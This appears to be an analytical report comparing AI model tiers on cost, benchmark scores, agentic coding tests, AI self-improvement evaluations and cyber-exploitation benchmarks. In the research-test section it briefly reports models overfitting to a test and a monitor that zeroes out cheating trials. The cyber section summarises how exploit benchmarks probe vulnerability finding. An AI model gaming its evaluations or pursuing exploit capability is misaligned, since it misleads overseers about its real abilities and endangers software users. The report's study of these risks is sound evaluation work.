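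The score gap between tiers depends on how difficult the test is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores on two sets of health questions. On HealthBench Professional, which covers work that clinicians do, Sol scored 60.5, Terra 57.7 and Luna 55.7. On the older HealthBench, Sol and Terra tied at 57.0 and Luna scored 55.8. OpenAI believes the older test is close to the point where noise prevents frontier models from scoring higher. A buyer who saw only the older test's scores might conclude that the tiers barely differ.

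By November the top scores were 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT‑6.2 Astra, 60 for Carbon, 59 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT‑6.2 Sol. Fable's score is from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and the others are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts GPT‑6.2 Astra five points above GPT‑6 Astra, at 57. Google's own figure of 61 for Neon would place its middle tier a point above its flagship, Carbon, but that difference is too small to mean anything. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored only 36, which put Anthropic's small tier 23 points behind its middle tier, Opus 5.5. The three GPT‑5.6 models had been within 8 points of each other, though on a different version of the index.

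GPT‑6.2 Sol matched the score of GPT‑6 Astra, the flagship of early September, at about 15% of its cost per task. Astra cost $6.24 per task in October, so Sol cost roughly 94 cents. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54, about 28 times as much as Sol, although its token prices are only four times Sol's.

### Why token prices mislead

The price list has separate rates for different kinds of token. Input that the developer has stored from an earlier request (a cache hit) is cheap, while storing it in the first place (a cache write) can cost more than ordinary input. The cost of a task is

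*p*ᵢₙ*n*ᵢₙ + *p*write *n*write + *p*hit *n*hit + *p*out *n*out,

where each *p* is a price per token and each *n* is the number of tokens of that kind. A price list contains only the *p*'s. The *n*'s depend on the model, on how much it thinks and on how many steps it takes.

Anthropic cut the price of cached input for Fable 5.1 from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens and left its other prices unchanged. *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the average task on the index still cost $3.76, 20% more than on Fable 5. The main reason was that Fable 5.1 generated 1.7 times as many output tokens, at $50 per million. The lower cache price saved about $1.40 per agentic task, which implies that each task used about 1.9 million tokens of cached input.

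Fable 5.2 is a more extreme case. Anthropic lowered the input and output prices by 20%, yet the cost per task doubled, from $13.04 for Fable 5.1 in October to $26.54 in November. These figures come from versions 5.0 and 5.0.1 of the index, which differ only in how they grade the physics questions. The score rose from 49 to 65, but Fable 5.2 took 44 minutes on an average task, while the median for comparable models was 13 minutes.

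Over the whole index, Fable 5.2 processed 28.3 billion tokens of input and generated 275 million tokens of output. The output cost $11,000. The input cost somewhere between about $4,500, if every token had qualified for the 98% cache discount, and about $226,000, at the full price of $8 per million. A customer whose software uses the cache poorly could pay many times more than Artificial Analysis did for the same work.

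Cost per task also depends on how it is averaged. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) divided the total cost of a run by the number of tasks. It now averages the cost within each test and combines these averages using the index weights. The change matters because AA‑Omniscience and HLE‑Diamond contain 4,000 of the about 5,200 tasks, all short questions, but account for only a quarter of the index. If a short question cost 10 cents and every other task cost $10, the average would be $2.32 under the old method and $7.53 under the new one.

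Dollar figures from different months are therefore no more comparable than scores. GPT‑5.6 Sol went from $1.04 per task in July to $1.99 in September, even though OpenAI had cut its token prices from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20. (September reports called GPT‑6 Sol's price of $2 and $10 a halving because they compared it with the reduced price.) The ratio between two models' costs seems more stable. By the figures in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), GPT‑6.1 Sol cost 22% as much as GPT‑6 Astra on version 4.3. On version 5 it cost 20% as much, although both models' costs had nearly doubled.

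### Effort curves and the Pareto frontier

Most of the scores above come from a model's highest effort setting. Lower settings give other combinations of score and cost, which together form a curve. On version 5, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort for $0.98 per task and 58 at maximum effort for $10.04. That is 23 more points for about ten times the cost, or about seven points per doubling of cost if each doubling added the same amount.

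Score probably does not rise evenly with price, because the last step up tends to add the least. On the index as it stood at the start of September, Fable 5.1 scored 65 at extra-high effort for $2.72 and 66 at maximum effort for $3.76. Maximum effort therefore cost 38% more for a one-point gain that is well within the noise.

Economists describe such choices with the Pareto frontier. A model at a given effort setting is on the frontier if no alternative offers a higher score at the same or lower cost, or the same score at a lower cost. Any option off the frontier is a poor choice on score and cost alone. The table applies this test to six options from late October. Carbon's figures come from Tom's Hardware and the rest from Artificial Analysis.

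| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | On the frontier of these six? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 | Yes |
| GPT‑6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 | Yes |
| GPT‑6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 59 | $7.76 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 | No, Carbon is better and cheaper |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 49 | $13.04 | No, four options are better and cheaper |

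Opus 5.5 at low effort would drop out of a longer list, because GPT‑6.1 Terra at maximum effort had one of the ten highest scores and cost $0.96.

The scores of neighbouring tiers overlap, depending on the effort setting. Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort scored 36, about the same as Opus 5.5 at low effort. GPT‑6.1 Sol at maximum effort scored 55, the same as GPT‑6 Astra at extra-high effort in Artificial Analysis's table for that model. A comparison between tiers therefore needs to state both effort settings. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic advises starting with Opus 5.5 at medium effort.

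A whole tier can be worse value than the other tiers in its family. Artificial Analysis's *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that, for every effort setting of Terra, some setting of Sol or Luna scored higher at no extra cost or matched it for less. On this evidence, a customer who could choose both model and effort had no reason to pick Terra. But each score is an average over nine tests, so Terra may still have been the best buy for particular jobs.

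### The gap as a lag

Index points are hard to interpret, so it helps to express the gap between tiers as a time lag. A cheaper model's lag is the number of days from the release of the earlier flagship it matches to its own release.

If Luna performs about as well as GPT‑5.4 on ExploitGym, a test of cyber capability, then at the preview on 26 June it was 113 days behind GPT‑5.4's release by OpenAI on 5 March 2026. If Terra performs about as well on it as GPT‑5.5, released on 23 April, then Terra was 64 days behind. Terra and GPT‑5.5 both scored 55 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, which supports the second match.

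These numbers are approximate. OpenAI's best index score rose from 55 to 59 in the 64 days between GPT‑5.5 and the preview of Sol, or about one point every 16 days. At that pace, an error of 1.5 points in Terra's score would change its lag by 24 days. The earlier models came out 49 days apart, so a model that scores between them could have any lag from 64 to 113 days. Counting from the general release on 9 July instead of the preview adds 13 days to both ends of that range.

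How far behind Luna appears also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Luna scored 51 points on the index, the same as GLM‑5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI dates GLM‑5.2 to 16 June, ten days before the preview. Luna may have been almost four months behind OpenAI's own frontier but level with the newest open competitor.

The lag varies widely among later models. GPT‑6.1 Sol came within a point of GPT‑6 Astra after 26 days, and GPT‑6.2 Sol matched it after 75. But on Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, GPT‑6.1 Sol was two points below GPT‑6 Astra in September, and GPT‑6.2 Sol then scored three points below GPT‑6.1 Sol, so Sol had not caught up by that measure. Anthropic's middle tier was already ahead, with Opus 5.5 scoring nine points more than Fable 5.1, a flagship released earlier the same month.

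Anthropic's middle tier had already been catching up. Aigazine, a small news site, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 trailed Opus 4.6 by two points, down from seven a generation earlier. Sonnet 4.6 used about three times as many output tokens as Sonnet 4.5, so some of the narrowing came from more thinking per task. Running the full index cost about $2,088 for Sonnet 4.6, compared with $733 for Sonnet 4.5.

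A lag of two to three months is a reasonable guess for OpenAI's middle tier in 2026, give or take several weeks. A better estimate would need many tests on a common scale. In October, Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index that places the main language models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale, as ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) explains. Calculating lags on that scale would at least avoid the jumps between versions.

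### Whether capability is getting cheaper

Short lags imply that a given level of capability soon becomes cheap. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, with better algorithms accounting for about a factor of three. Some drops in 2026 were even faster. GPT‑6.2 Sol matched GPT‑6 Astra at less than a sixth of the cost after 75 days. In July, the lowest cost for a score of 51 fell from $0.32 to $0.21 within about a week, when Luna undercut GLM‑5.2, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). These are striking individual cases, and annualizing them would exaggerate the trend.

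The cost of the best available score has meanwhile risen, at least at Anthropic. It went up 20% from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, then doubled with Fable 5.2. 24/7 Wall St. took the first increase as a sign that frontier reasoning was getting more expensive while open competitors pushed prices down elsewhere.

The two trends are compatible because one is in the price of a fixed score and the other is in the price of the leading model. Which one matters depends on the customer. A company that sorts invoices needs the same ability every year, so it can move to a cheaper tier as soon as one is good enough. A company that wants the best available help with research will keep moving to the newest flagship, and its bill may rise even as every older level of ability gets cheaper.

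A stronger objection to the fixed-score figures is that equal scores may not mean equal capability, because a cheap model may have trained on material that resembles the public tests. Version 5 of the index, which gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers, widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. ITHome read this as evidence that public question sets had inflated some scores. But version 5 also gave more weight to long agentic tasks, and cheap models may simply be worse at those. Under either explanation, calculations based on older, public tests would overstate how quickly the cheaper models have caught up.

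## Developers' own tests of agentic work

Cheap models may fall furthest behind on long agentic tasks, which developers test directly by giving a model a job to do on a computer. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated system that the testers can reset before every attempt. Software called the harness gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model declares the job finished or time runs out. A program then checks the files and services the model has left behind, rather than relying on the model's final message.

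Terminal‑Bench, which Stanford University and the Laude Institute launched in 2025, works this way. One of its tasks, configure-git-webserver, asks the agent to set up a server so that a user can upload a web page with Git, a common tool for tracking changes to files, and then view the page over the web. An attempt might go like this:

1. The agent checks which programs the machine has and installs Git and a web server if they are missing.
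2. It creates an empty Git repository at the address in the instructions and starts the web server.
3. It writes a short script that copies every uploaded page into the folder from which the web server reads.
4. It uploads a page of its own as a trial. If the page does not appear, it reads the error message and corrects the set-up.
5. When the agent stops, the checking program plays the part of the user. It uploads a new page, requests it from the web server and compares the text.

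The agent passes if the text matches. An agent that does everything else correctly but does not start the web server scores zero, the same as an agent that does nothing.

All-or-nothing scoring magnifies small differences in reliability. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 98% of the time will finish the task 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), while a model that is right 99% of the time will finish it 82% of the time. With 100 steps, the figures are 13% and 37%. Real agents do better than this because they can notice and undo mistakes, but the calculation helps explain how two tiers can perform similarly in a short conversation and very differently on a long task.

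### What the main launch tests measure

In OpenAI's description, Terminal‑Bench 2.1 tests workflows that need planning, iteration and the coordination of tools.

SWE‑bench tests software repair by giving a model a copy of a real project and a user's description of a problem, which the model has to fix by changing the code. A checking program then runs tests that the model doesn't see while it works. Tests that failed before the original programmers fixed the problem should now pass, and tests that already passed should still pass, which catches repairs that break something else. SWE‑bench Verified is a set of 500 such problems that human reviewers approved, and SWE‑bench Pro is a later, harder set.

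GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers office work from 44 occupations. Professionals wrote the tasks from their own experience, and each task requires a finished product such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Because no program can check a legal brief, other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, GPT‑5.2 Thinking scored 70.9% in December 2025, up from 38.8% for GPT‑5 Thinking. OpenAI described this as expert-level performance on well-specified tasks, but working out what a client wants is a large part of many of these jobs.

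Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval‑AA, in which language models judge the work and the result is an Elo rating. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced the family's general release in July, gives GDPval‑AA scores for every tier.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT‑5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal‑Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 87.4% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| SWE‑bench Pro | 64.6% | 63.4% | 62.7% | 59.4% |
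| Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) | 52.7% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 46.9% |
| GDPval‑AA v2 (Elo) | 1,748 | 1,593 | 1,592 | 1,494 |

On the first three tests, all the models in the family score within about four points of each other. Terminal‑Bench 2 has only 89 tasks, so a score near 88% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and the 1.4-point gap between Sol and Terra could easily be due to chance. Sol reached 91.9% in ultra mode, which runs four agents in parallel by default, so running more agents raised the score more than switching from Terra to Sol did.

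GDPval‑AA separates the flagship much more clearly. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads by *d* points should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of its comparisons. Sol's lead of 155 points over Terra means that judges should prefer its work about 71% of the time. Terra and Luna are level, although Terra costs two and a half times as much per token. Sol also led Terra by 12 points on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

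A single announcement can give two scores for the same model on the same test. OpenAI reports Sol's score on Agents' Last Exam as 53.6 in the text and 52.7% in the table. The figures may come from different effort settings, but Sol's margin over a competitor depends on which one the reader uses.

### Scores from the newest launches

Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.2 show how much the gap between two neighbouring tiers can vary. The FrontierSWE figures in this table come from TecAdmin, and the others come from thezvi.

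| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Fable's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal‑Bench‑Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 58.7% | 15.9 points |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% | 62.3% | 7.6 points |
| CursorBench 4.0 (programming) | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Terminal‑Bench 4.0 | 67.6% | 66.4% | 1.2 points |
| ProgramBench (programming) | 85.6% | 91.2% | −5.6 points |

Fable costs twice as much per token as Opus. The results justify that price best for scientific work and hardly at all for general command-line work. According to thezvi, Opus also kept its lead on GDPval‑AA, and its remaining advantages include tests in which a judge assesses the finished product. People may find Opus's documents better even where Fable solves more problems.

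Fable led other companies' flagships on some tests and trailed them on others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that GPT‑6 Astra scored 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2% on FrontierSWE v2, both below Fable. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Carbon led with 53.9%, followed by Fable with 51.4% and Astra with 41.4%.

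OpenAI followed eight days later with GPT‑6.2, but mostly reported gains over its earlier models instead of absolute scores. On GDPval v2, a new internal version with longer projects, OpenAI reports that GPT‑6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT‑6 Astra and that GPT‑6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than GPT‑6.1 Sol. Without the starting scores, people outside the company can't work out how far apart Astra and Sol are, and they can't rerun the test because it is internal.

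OpenAI says that GPT‑6.2 Astra scored 9 points higher than GPT‑6 Astra on Terminal‑Bench‑Science. Anthropic's launch table listed GPT‑6 Astra at 68.1%, so the new model would score about 77%, slightly ahead of Fable 5.2. This estimate assumes that both companies measured the older model in the same way, which they may not have done.

The lower tiers get less attention in these comparisons. GPT‑6.2 has no Terra or Luna, so its launch brought no new results for either. The Terminal‑Bench 4.0 comparison in thezvi's account includes Fable, Opus and GPT‑6.1 Sol, which had 58.2% on the public leaderboard, but not Claude Haiku 5.5. Google published a result for Hydrogen, its small tier, but on Terminal‑Bench 4.1 instead of 4.0. These omissions make it harder for buyers, and for anyone worried about misuse, to see how quickly agentic ability is spreading to the cheapest models.

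### Checking the developers' figures

Anthropic's table listed a Terminal‑Bench 4.0 score of 57.9% for GPT‑6 Astra, made by its competitor OpenAI, while Artificial Analysis measured 60%. The coding tests in the Artificial Analysis index have at most 132 tasks, so a score near 58% has a standard error of at least 4.3 points. The 2.1-point difference could easily arise by chance, without bias in either test, and the agreement is good evidence that neither figure is badly wrong.

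Developers sometimes copy competitors' scores instead of running the competing models themselves. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Anthropic took competitors' scores for the Fable 5 system card from the cards those competitors had published. Copying saves money and lets each company present its model at its best, but the scores in such a table may come from different harnesses and effort settings.

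Fable sometimes falls back to older models during a test. According to Digital Applied, Opus 4.8 took over partway through 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal‑Bench, so the score measures the two models together. It still reflects what a customer would get, as long as the customer's software also uses the fallback.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much fallback models can affect a score. Vals, an independent testing company, ran Fable 5.1 on Terminal‑Bench 2.1 with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, and the combination passed 227 of 267 attempts (85.02%). When Vals counted every attempt that used a fallback as a failure, the total fell to 211 (79.03%). Of the 23 attempts that used a fallback, 16 had passed.

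A third way to handle the problem is to leave out the affected tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared GPT‑6.2 Astra's score on all 122 tasks of Agents' Last Exam with Fable 5.2's score on 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Astra led by 5.5 points. If the score is a simple average, full marks on the nine missing tasks would have closed that gap only if Fable 5.2 had scored about 25 or less on the other 113. The older Fable 5 had already scored 40.5 in July, so the exclusion cannot explain Astra's lead, though the two models also ran at different effort settings.

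### The rise and decline of SWE‑bench

SWE‑bench has the best-documented problems of any agentic benchmark. Researchers led by a group at Princeton University published it in October 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The best model they tested, Claude 2, solved about 2%.

Many of the problems turned out to be unfair. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review a large sample, and it discarded about two-thirds of the sample based on their judgements. Some of the users' descriptions were too vague to act on, and some of the tests could reject a valid repair. In August 2024 OpenAI released 500 of the remaining problems as SWE‑bench Verified. It became the standard measure of programming ability, and AI developers put it near the top of their launch tables.

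By late 2025, the leading scores were close together. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 pushes coding SOTA, but its physics intuition still lags* (Buntz, 2025) reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 82% when the system made several attempts in parallel and selected one. In November, ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5, ahead of GPT‑5.1 Codex Max at 77.9% and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2%. GPT‑5.2 reached 80% in December, according to The Decoder.

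The standard error of a score near 80% on 500 problems is 1.8 points, so Opus 4.5 and GPT‑5.2 were effectively tied. The middle-tier Sonnet scored higher with parallel attempts than the newer flagship did with a single attempt. According to ITPro, Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5's score with 76% fewer output tokens, so the more expensive model could cost less per job.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified to measure the progress of frontier models. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of the audited problems. The most common flaw was that a test required one specific implementation and so rejected other fixes that worked. Some tests checked for features that the problem description never mentioned.

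That amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500. The true number could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the problems that models usually solved. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, so it failed about 95 problems. Flawed tests may have caused a large share of those failures, so developers had been competing for the last few points on problems where correct answers often failed the tests.

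OpenAI also found signs of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE‑bench is particularly vulnerable because its problems and their repairs come from public websites where AI developers collect training text. When OpenAI gave leading models from several companies hints about a problem, some could reproduce details of the original repair that should not have been available to them. Contamination can therefore help a model pass flawed tests that unfairly require the original programmers' choices and reject other valid repairs.

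Contamination may also exaggerate the flagship's lead over smaller models, because large models tend to memorise more of their training text. The audit does not show how many points any model gained from contamination. The total effect is hard to measure because a model may also benefit from text it has seen but cannot recite.

OpenAI recommended SWE‑bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, published it in September 2025 with 1,865 problems from 41 projects. The company kept some of the problems private and took the public ones from projects whose licences discourage commercial use, hoping that developers had not trained on them. The Decoder describes the tasks as realistic and covering four programming languages, and reports that GPT‑5.2 Thinking solved 55.6%, up from 50.8% for GPT‑5.1 Thinking.

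Pro has similar problems. About 30% of the tasks in its public set are broken, according to a July 2026 estimate. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. But OpenAI's July table lists scores of 80% for Claude Fable 5 and 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5, so some of the broken tasks must be passable. Their tests may be too lenient, or a model may have guessed what the tests required or seen the answer. The scores alone are not enough to tell which of these happened.

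The same doubt applies to comparisons within the GPT‑5.6 family. Sol, Terra and Luna score within two points of one another on SWE‑bench Pro, and an error rate of 30% is large enough to hide a real difference between them or create a false one. The wider gap of 15 points between Sol and Fable 5 is harder to dismiss, but it could partly reflect how well each model handles bad tests.

### Tests of AI research work

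Developers also use agentic tests to judge risks, such as the risk that a model could speed up AI research so much that capabilities grow faster than people can test and control them. OpenAI calls this category AI self-improvement. It replaced its older tests in this category for GPT‑5.6. OpenAI says one was close to saturation and another contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions.

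In the new debugging test, models had to find and resolve 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to resolve. It also includes six auditing tasks, which test whether a model can rediscover bad behaviour or a faulty training environment without hints about what to look for. Because the material is internal, contamination is less likely than with SWE‑bench, but outsiders cannot inspect the bugs.

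The NanoGPT test gives an agent one H100 chip and a working program that trains a small language model. The agent has to change the program so that training reaches a set level of quality sooner. The score is the fraction of the original training time that the agent saves, so 0 means no improvement and 1 would mean that training took no time.

PostTrainBench Lite covers a later stage, in which developers turn a raw model that merely continues text into one that is good at particular tasks. The agent receives a small open model, one H100, internet access, a collection of datasets and five hours. OpenAI uses 12 combinations, pairing each of three models with four tests of mathematics, programming or the use of software tools. The agent has to choose the training data and method, run the training and learn from its own intermediate results. The score for each trial is

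clamp( (*S*trial − *S*base) / (*S*instruct − *S*base), 0, 1 ),

where *S*trial is the test score of the agent's finished model, *S*base is the raw model's score and *S*instruct is the score of a reference version that professionals have already trained to follow instructions. "Clamp" means that results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1.

Suppose the raw model scores 30 and the reference version scores 70. An agent that raises the score to 50 has covered half the distance and earns 0.5. An agent that lowers the score to 20 earns 0, the same as an agent that changes nothing, and one that raises it to 80 earns only 1. An average of 0.5 could come from steady halfway progress or from an even mix of complete successes and failures. A language model also checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and any trial it flags earns 0.

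OpenAI published these results, along with those of KernelGen, a test of writing fast low-level code for the company's own hardware. The Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Index combines results from the suite.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT‑5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| KernelGen | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% |
| NanoGPT | 9.69% | 14.5% | 1.66% | 2.65% |
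| PostTrainBench Lite | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 38.8% |
| RSI Index | 57.9 | 56.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 |

Sol and Terra both did much better than GPT‑5.5. On debugging, the gain of about 18 points means seven or eight more bugs out of 41. The sample is small, but the improvement appears on every test, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Luna was roughly level with GPT‑5.5 on debugging and behind it on the other three tests.

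Terra scored higher than Sol on NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite. The 1.2-point gap on PostTrainBench Lite means little with only 12 combinations. The NanoGPT gap is larger in relative terms but comes from a single type of task, so Terra may not be better at research. KernelGen is the only one of the four tests on which the flagship clearly beat the middle tier.

The models also fell far short of the best human work on NanoGPT. If the original program took 100 minutes, Terra's score would correspond to about 85 minutes and Sol's to about 90. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which would correspond to less than 28 minutes.

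The index is harder to interpret because it isn't a plain average of the four test scores, which would be 47.3 for Sol and 30.2 for GPT‑5.5. OpenAI must weight or rescale the results or include something else, possibly the suite's fifth test, a revised version of MLE‑Bench with 72 data-science competition problems. Vals AI publishes a separate "RSI Index" with its own five tasks. Fable 5.1 ranked first on that index in September with 35.03%, a figure unrelated to OpenAI's 57.9.

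### Why the family stayed below High

OpenAI judged that Sol, Terra and Luna were all below the High threshold for self-improvement. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. None of the tests measures this effect directly. OpenAI set indicative thresholds for its biology tests, but the GPT‑5.6 card contains none for the research tests, so no particular score would have triggered the High rating.

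The judgement therefore depends on the weaknesses OpenAI observed. The models still failed many of the difficult bugs. Speeding up one small training run did not show that they could plan and operate a very large one. On PostTrainBench Lite they often relied on a narrow set of strategies, and at higher effort they sometimes tuned their work too closely to the test, which lowered their scores. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered other results and information from OpenAI and judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR's conclusion supports a rating below Critical, the level OpenAI reserves for such automation, more than a rating below High.

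Other OpenAI statements suggest a larger effect. In the July announcement, OpenAI said that Sol was speeding up internal research "across the board". While staff were testing GPT‑5.6, each active researcher generated more than twice as many output tokens a day as at the GPT‑5.5 peak. Over six months, the share of research computing power used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold. OpenAI rightly cautions that such figures do not measure research progress. Researchers can generate a great deal of text without discovering anything sooner.

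These statements are compatible with a rating below High, since a model can help every researcher a little without matching a skilled engineer. But the threshold concerns how much the model helps, and OpenAI did not publish an estimate of that. Comparing similar research projects with and without the model would provide much stronger evidence than another benchmark score.

The self-improvement rating changed within a few months. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT‑6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first public model rated High. It mentions no such rating for GPT‑6.2 Sol.

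## Developers' own tests of cyber capability

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and first rated one Critical on 1 September. The tests behind these ratings measure how well a model finds and uses security flaws in software, called vulnerabilities. An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about. Hardened software has extra protections that make its flaws difficult to exploit.

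### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI defines a High model as one that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". One way is to carry out complete operations automatically against targets that are "reasonably hardened". The other is to find and exploit, also automatically, flaws that would be useful in real attacks. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many critical systems with strong protections, and needs no human help.
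- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person supplies only a broad goal.

The High definition depends on how a model affects attackers, so price matters. A cheap model might remove a bottleneck for someone who wants to attack thousands of poorly protected websites, even if a better model exists at five times the price. The Critical definition covers what a model can do alone, whatever it costs. OpenAI does not quantify "reasonably" or "many", so much is left to the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that recommends a rating.

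OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains how the company chose its tests for High. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. The company tested these skills with capture-the-flag puzzles, a simulated network called a cyber range, and the CVE‑Bench benchmark.

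If severe attacks need all three skills, a clear weakness in one should count heavily against a High rating. But for GPT‑5.6, OpenAI listed only the puzzles and CVE‑Bench as tests for that rating. Evidence about complete network attacks came from outside evaluators.

### From puzzles to real software

OpenAI ran six cyber tests on GPT‑5.6, ranging from short puzzles to research on real software that lasted several days.

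| Test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag (63 puzzles) | Recover hidden text by breaking into a practice program or system | Choosing a target that may have no usable flaw |
| CVE‑Bench (34 flaws) | Find and exploit a flaw in a real web application without seeing its source code | Well-protected targets |
| ExploitBench (41 flaws) | Turn a known flaw in a browser component into increasing control over it | Finding the flaw and getting past the browser's other protections |
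| ExploitGym (869 flaws) | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | Finding the flaw |
| SEC‑Bench Pro (183 flaws) | Find a flaw in a browser component and prove that it exists | Turning the flaw into an attack |
| VulnLMP (no fixed number) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used, hardened software | Breaking into an organisation's network and staying there |

None of these tests has a defender who notices the attack and responds. Real attackers also have to choose a victim, hide evidence of the attack and do something harmful or profitable with their access.

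The capture-the-flag puzzles cover web applications, cryptography, reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code) and similar areas. Each puzzle has a solution by design, whereas a real attacker can spend weeks on software that has no usable flaw. The puzzles are also public, so they may have been in a model's training data.

OpenAI's experts consider the 40 vulnerabilities in CVE‑Bench relatively straightforward. The company uses the benchmark to measure how consistently models can exploit them, because failed attempts cost an attacker money and can alert a defender. It ran only 34 of the 40 because of technical problems, and found that the GPT‑5.6 models did slightly better than earlier generations. With 34 tasks, the standard error can be as large as 8.6 percentage points, so a slight improvement is weak evidence that the newer models are better.

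ExploitBench and ExploitGym both start from known flaws but score models differently. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench are in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A grading program checks for 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. For each flaw, OpenAI counted the steps that the model completed in any of five attempts and divided by 16, then averaged the results across all flaws. A model that completes half the steps for every flaw scores 50%, the same as a model that fully exploits half the flaws and completes no steps for the others, though the second model would be far more useful to an attacker.

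ExploitGym has 869 tasks, covering 502 flaws in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. For each task, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. There is no partial credit. The model passes a task only if it runs unauthorised code and a judging agent confirms that it used the intended flaw. Because there are so many tasks, chance affects the total score much less than in the other tests. At a score of 30%, the standard error is about 1.6 points.

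SEC‑Bench Pro tests whether a model can find a flaw in V8 or in SpiderMonkey, the equivalent component of Firefox, with only broad hints about the flaw's type and location. The model must then supply an input that makes the old version fail but not the repaired one. The V8 flaws in the set had earned their original finders about $1.5 million in rewards, so finding them was valuable even without an exploit.

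VulnLMP is the test that comes closest to the Critical definition. OpenAI gave GPT‑5.6 Sol the source code of hardened programs, including browsers, and software that could pursue many lines of research at once. A crash counted only as a lead until a separate checking system confirmed that it affected security. Sol worked for days at a time and found credible flaws. In one case it gained partial control through a flaw that GPT‑5.5 could only use to crash the program. But it never produced a complete exploit chain, which combines several flaws to get past each layer of protection. According to OpenAI, the main obstacle was judging which leads deserved more work.

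### Results for Sol, Terra and Luna

OpenAI reports that Sol scored 96.7% on the capture-the-flag puzzles. Terra scored below Sol but above GPT‑5.5, and Luna scored between GPT‑5.4 and GPT‑5.5. Results on ExploitGym were similar, with Sol ahead, Terra about level with GPT‑5.5 and Luna about level with GPT‑5.4. These results support the earlier estimates of cyber lags of 64 days for Terra and 113 days for Luna.

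All three models exceeded the puzzle score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. OpenAI had already rated GPT‑5.4 High, so it would have been hard to rate Luna lower without changing the standard.

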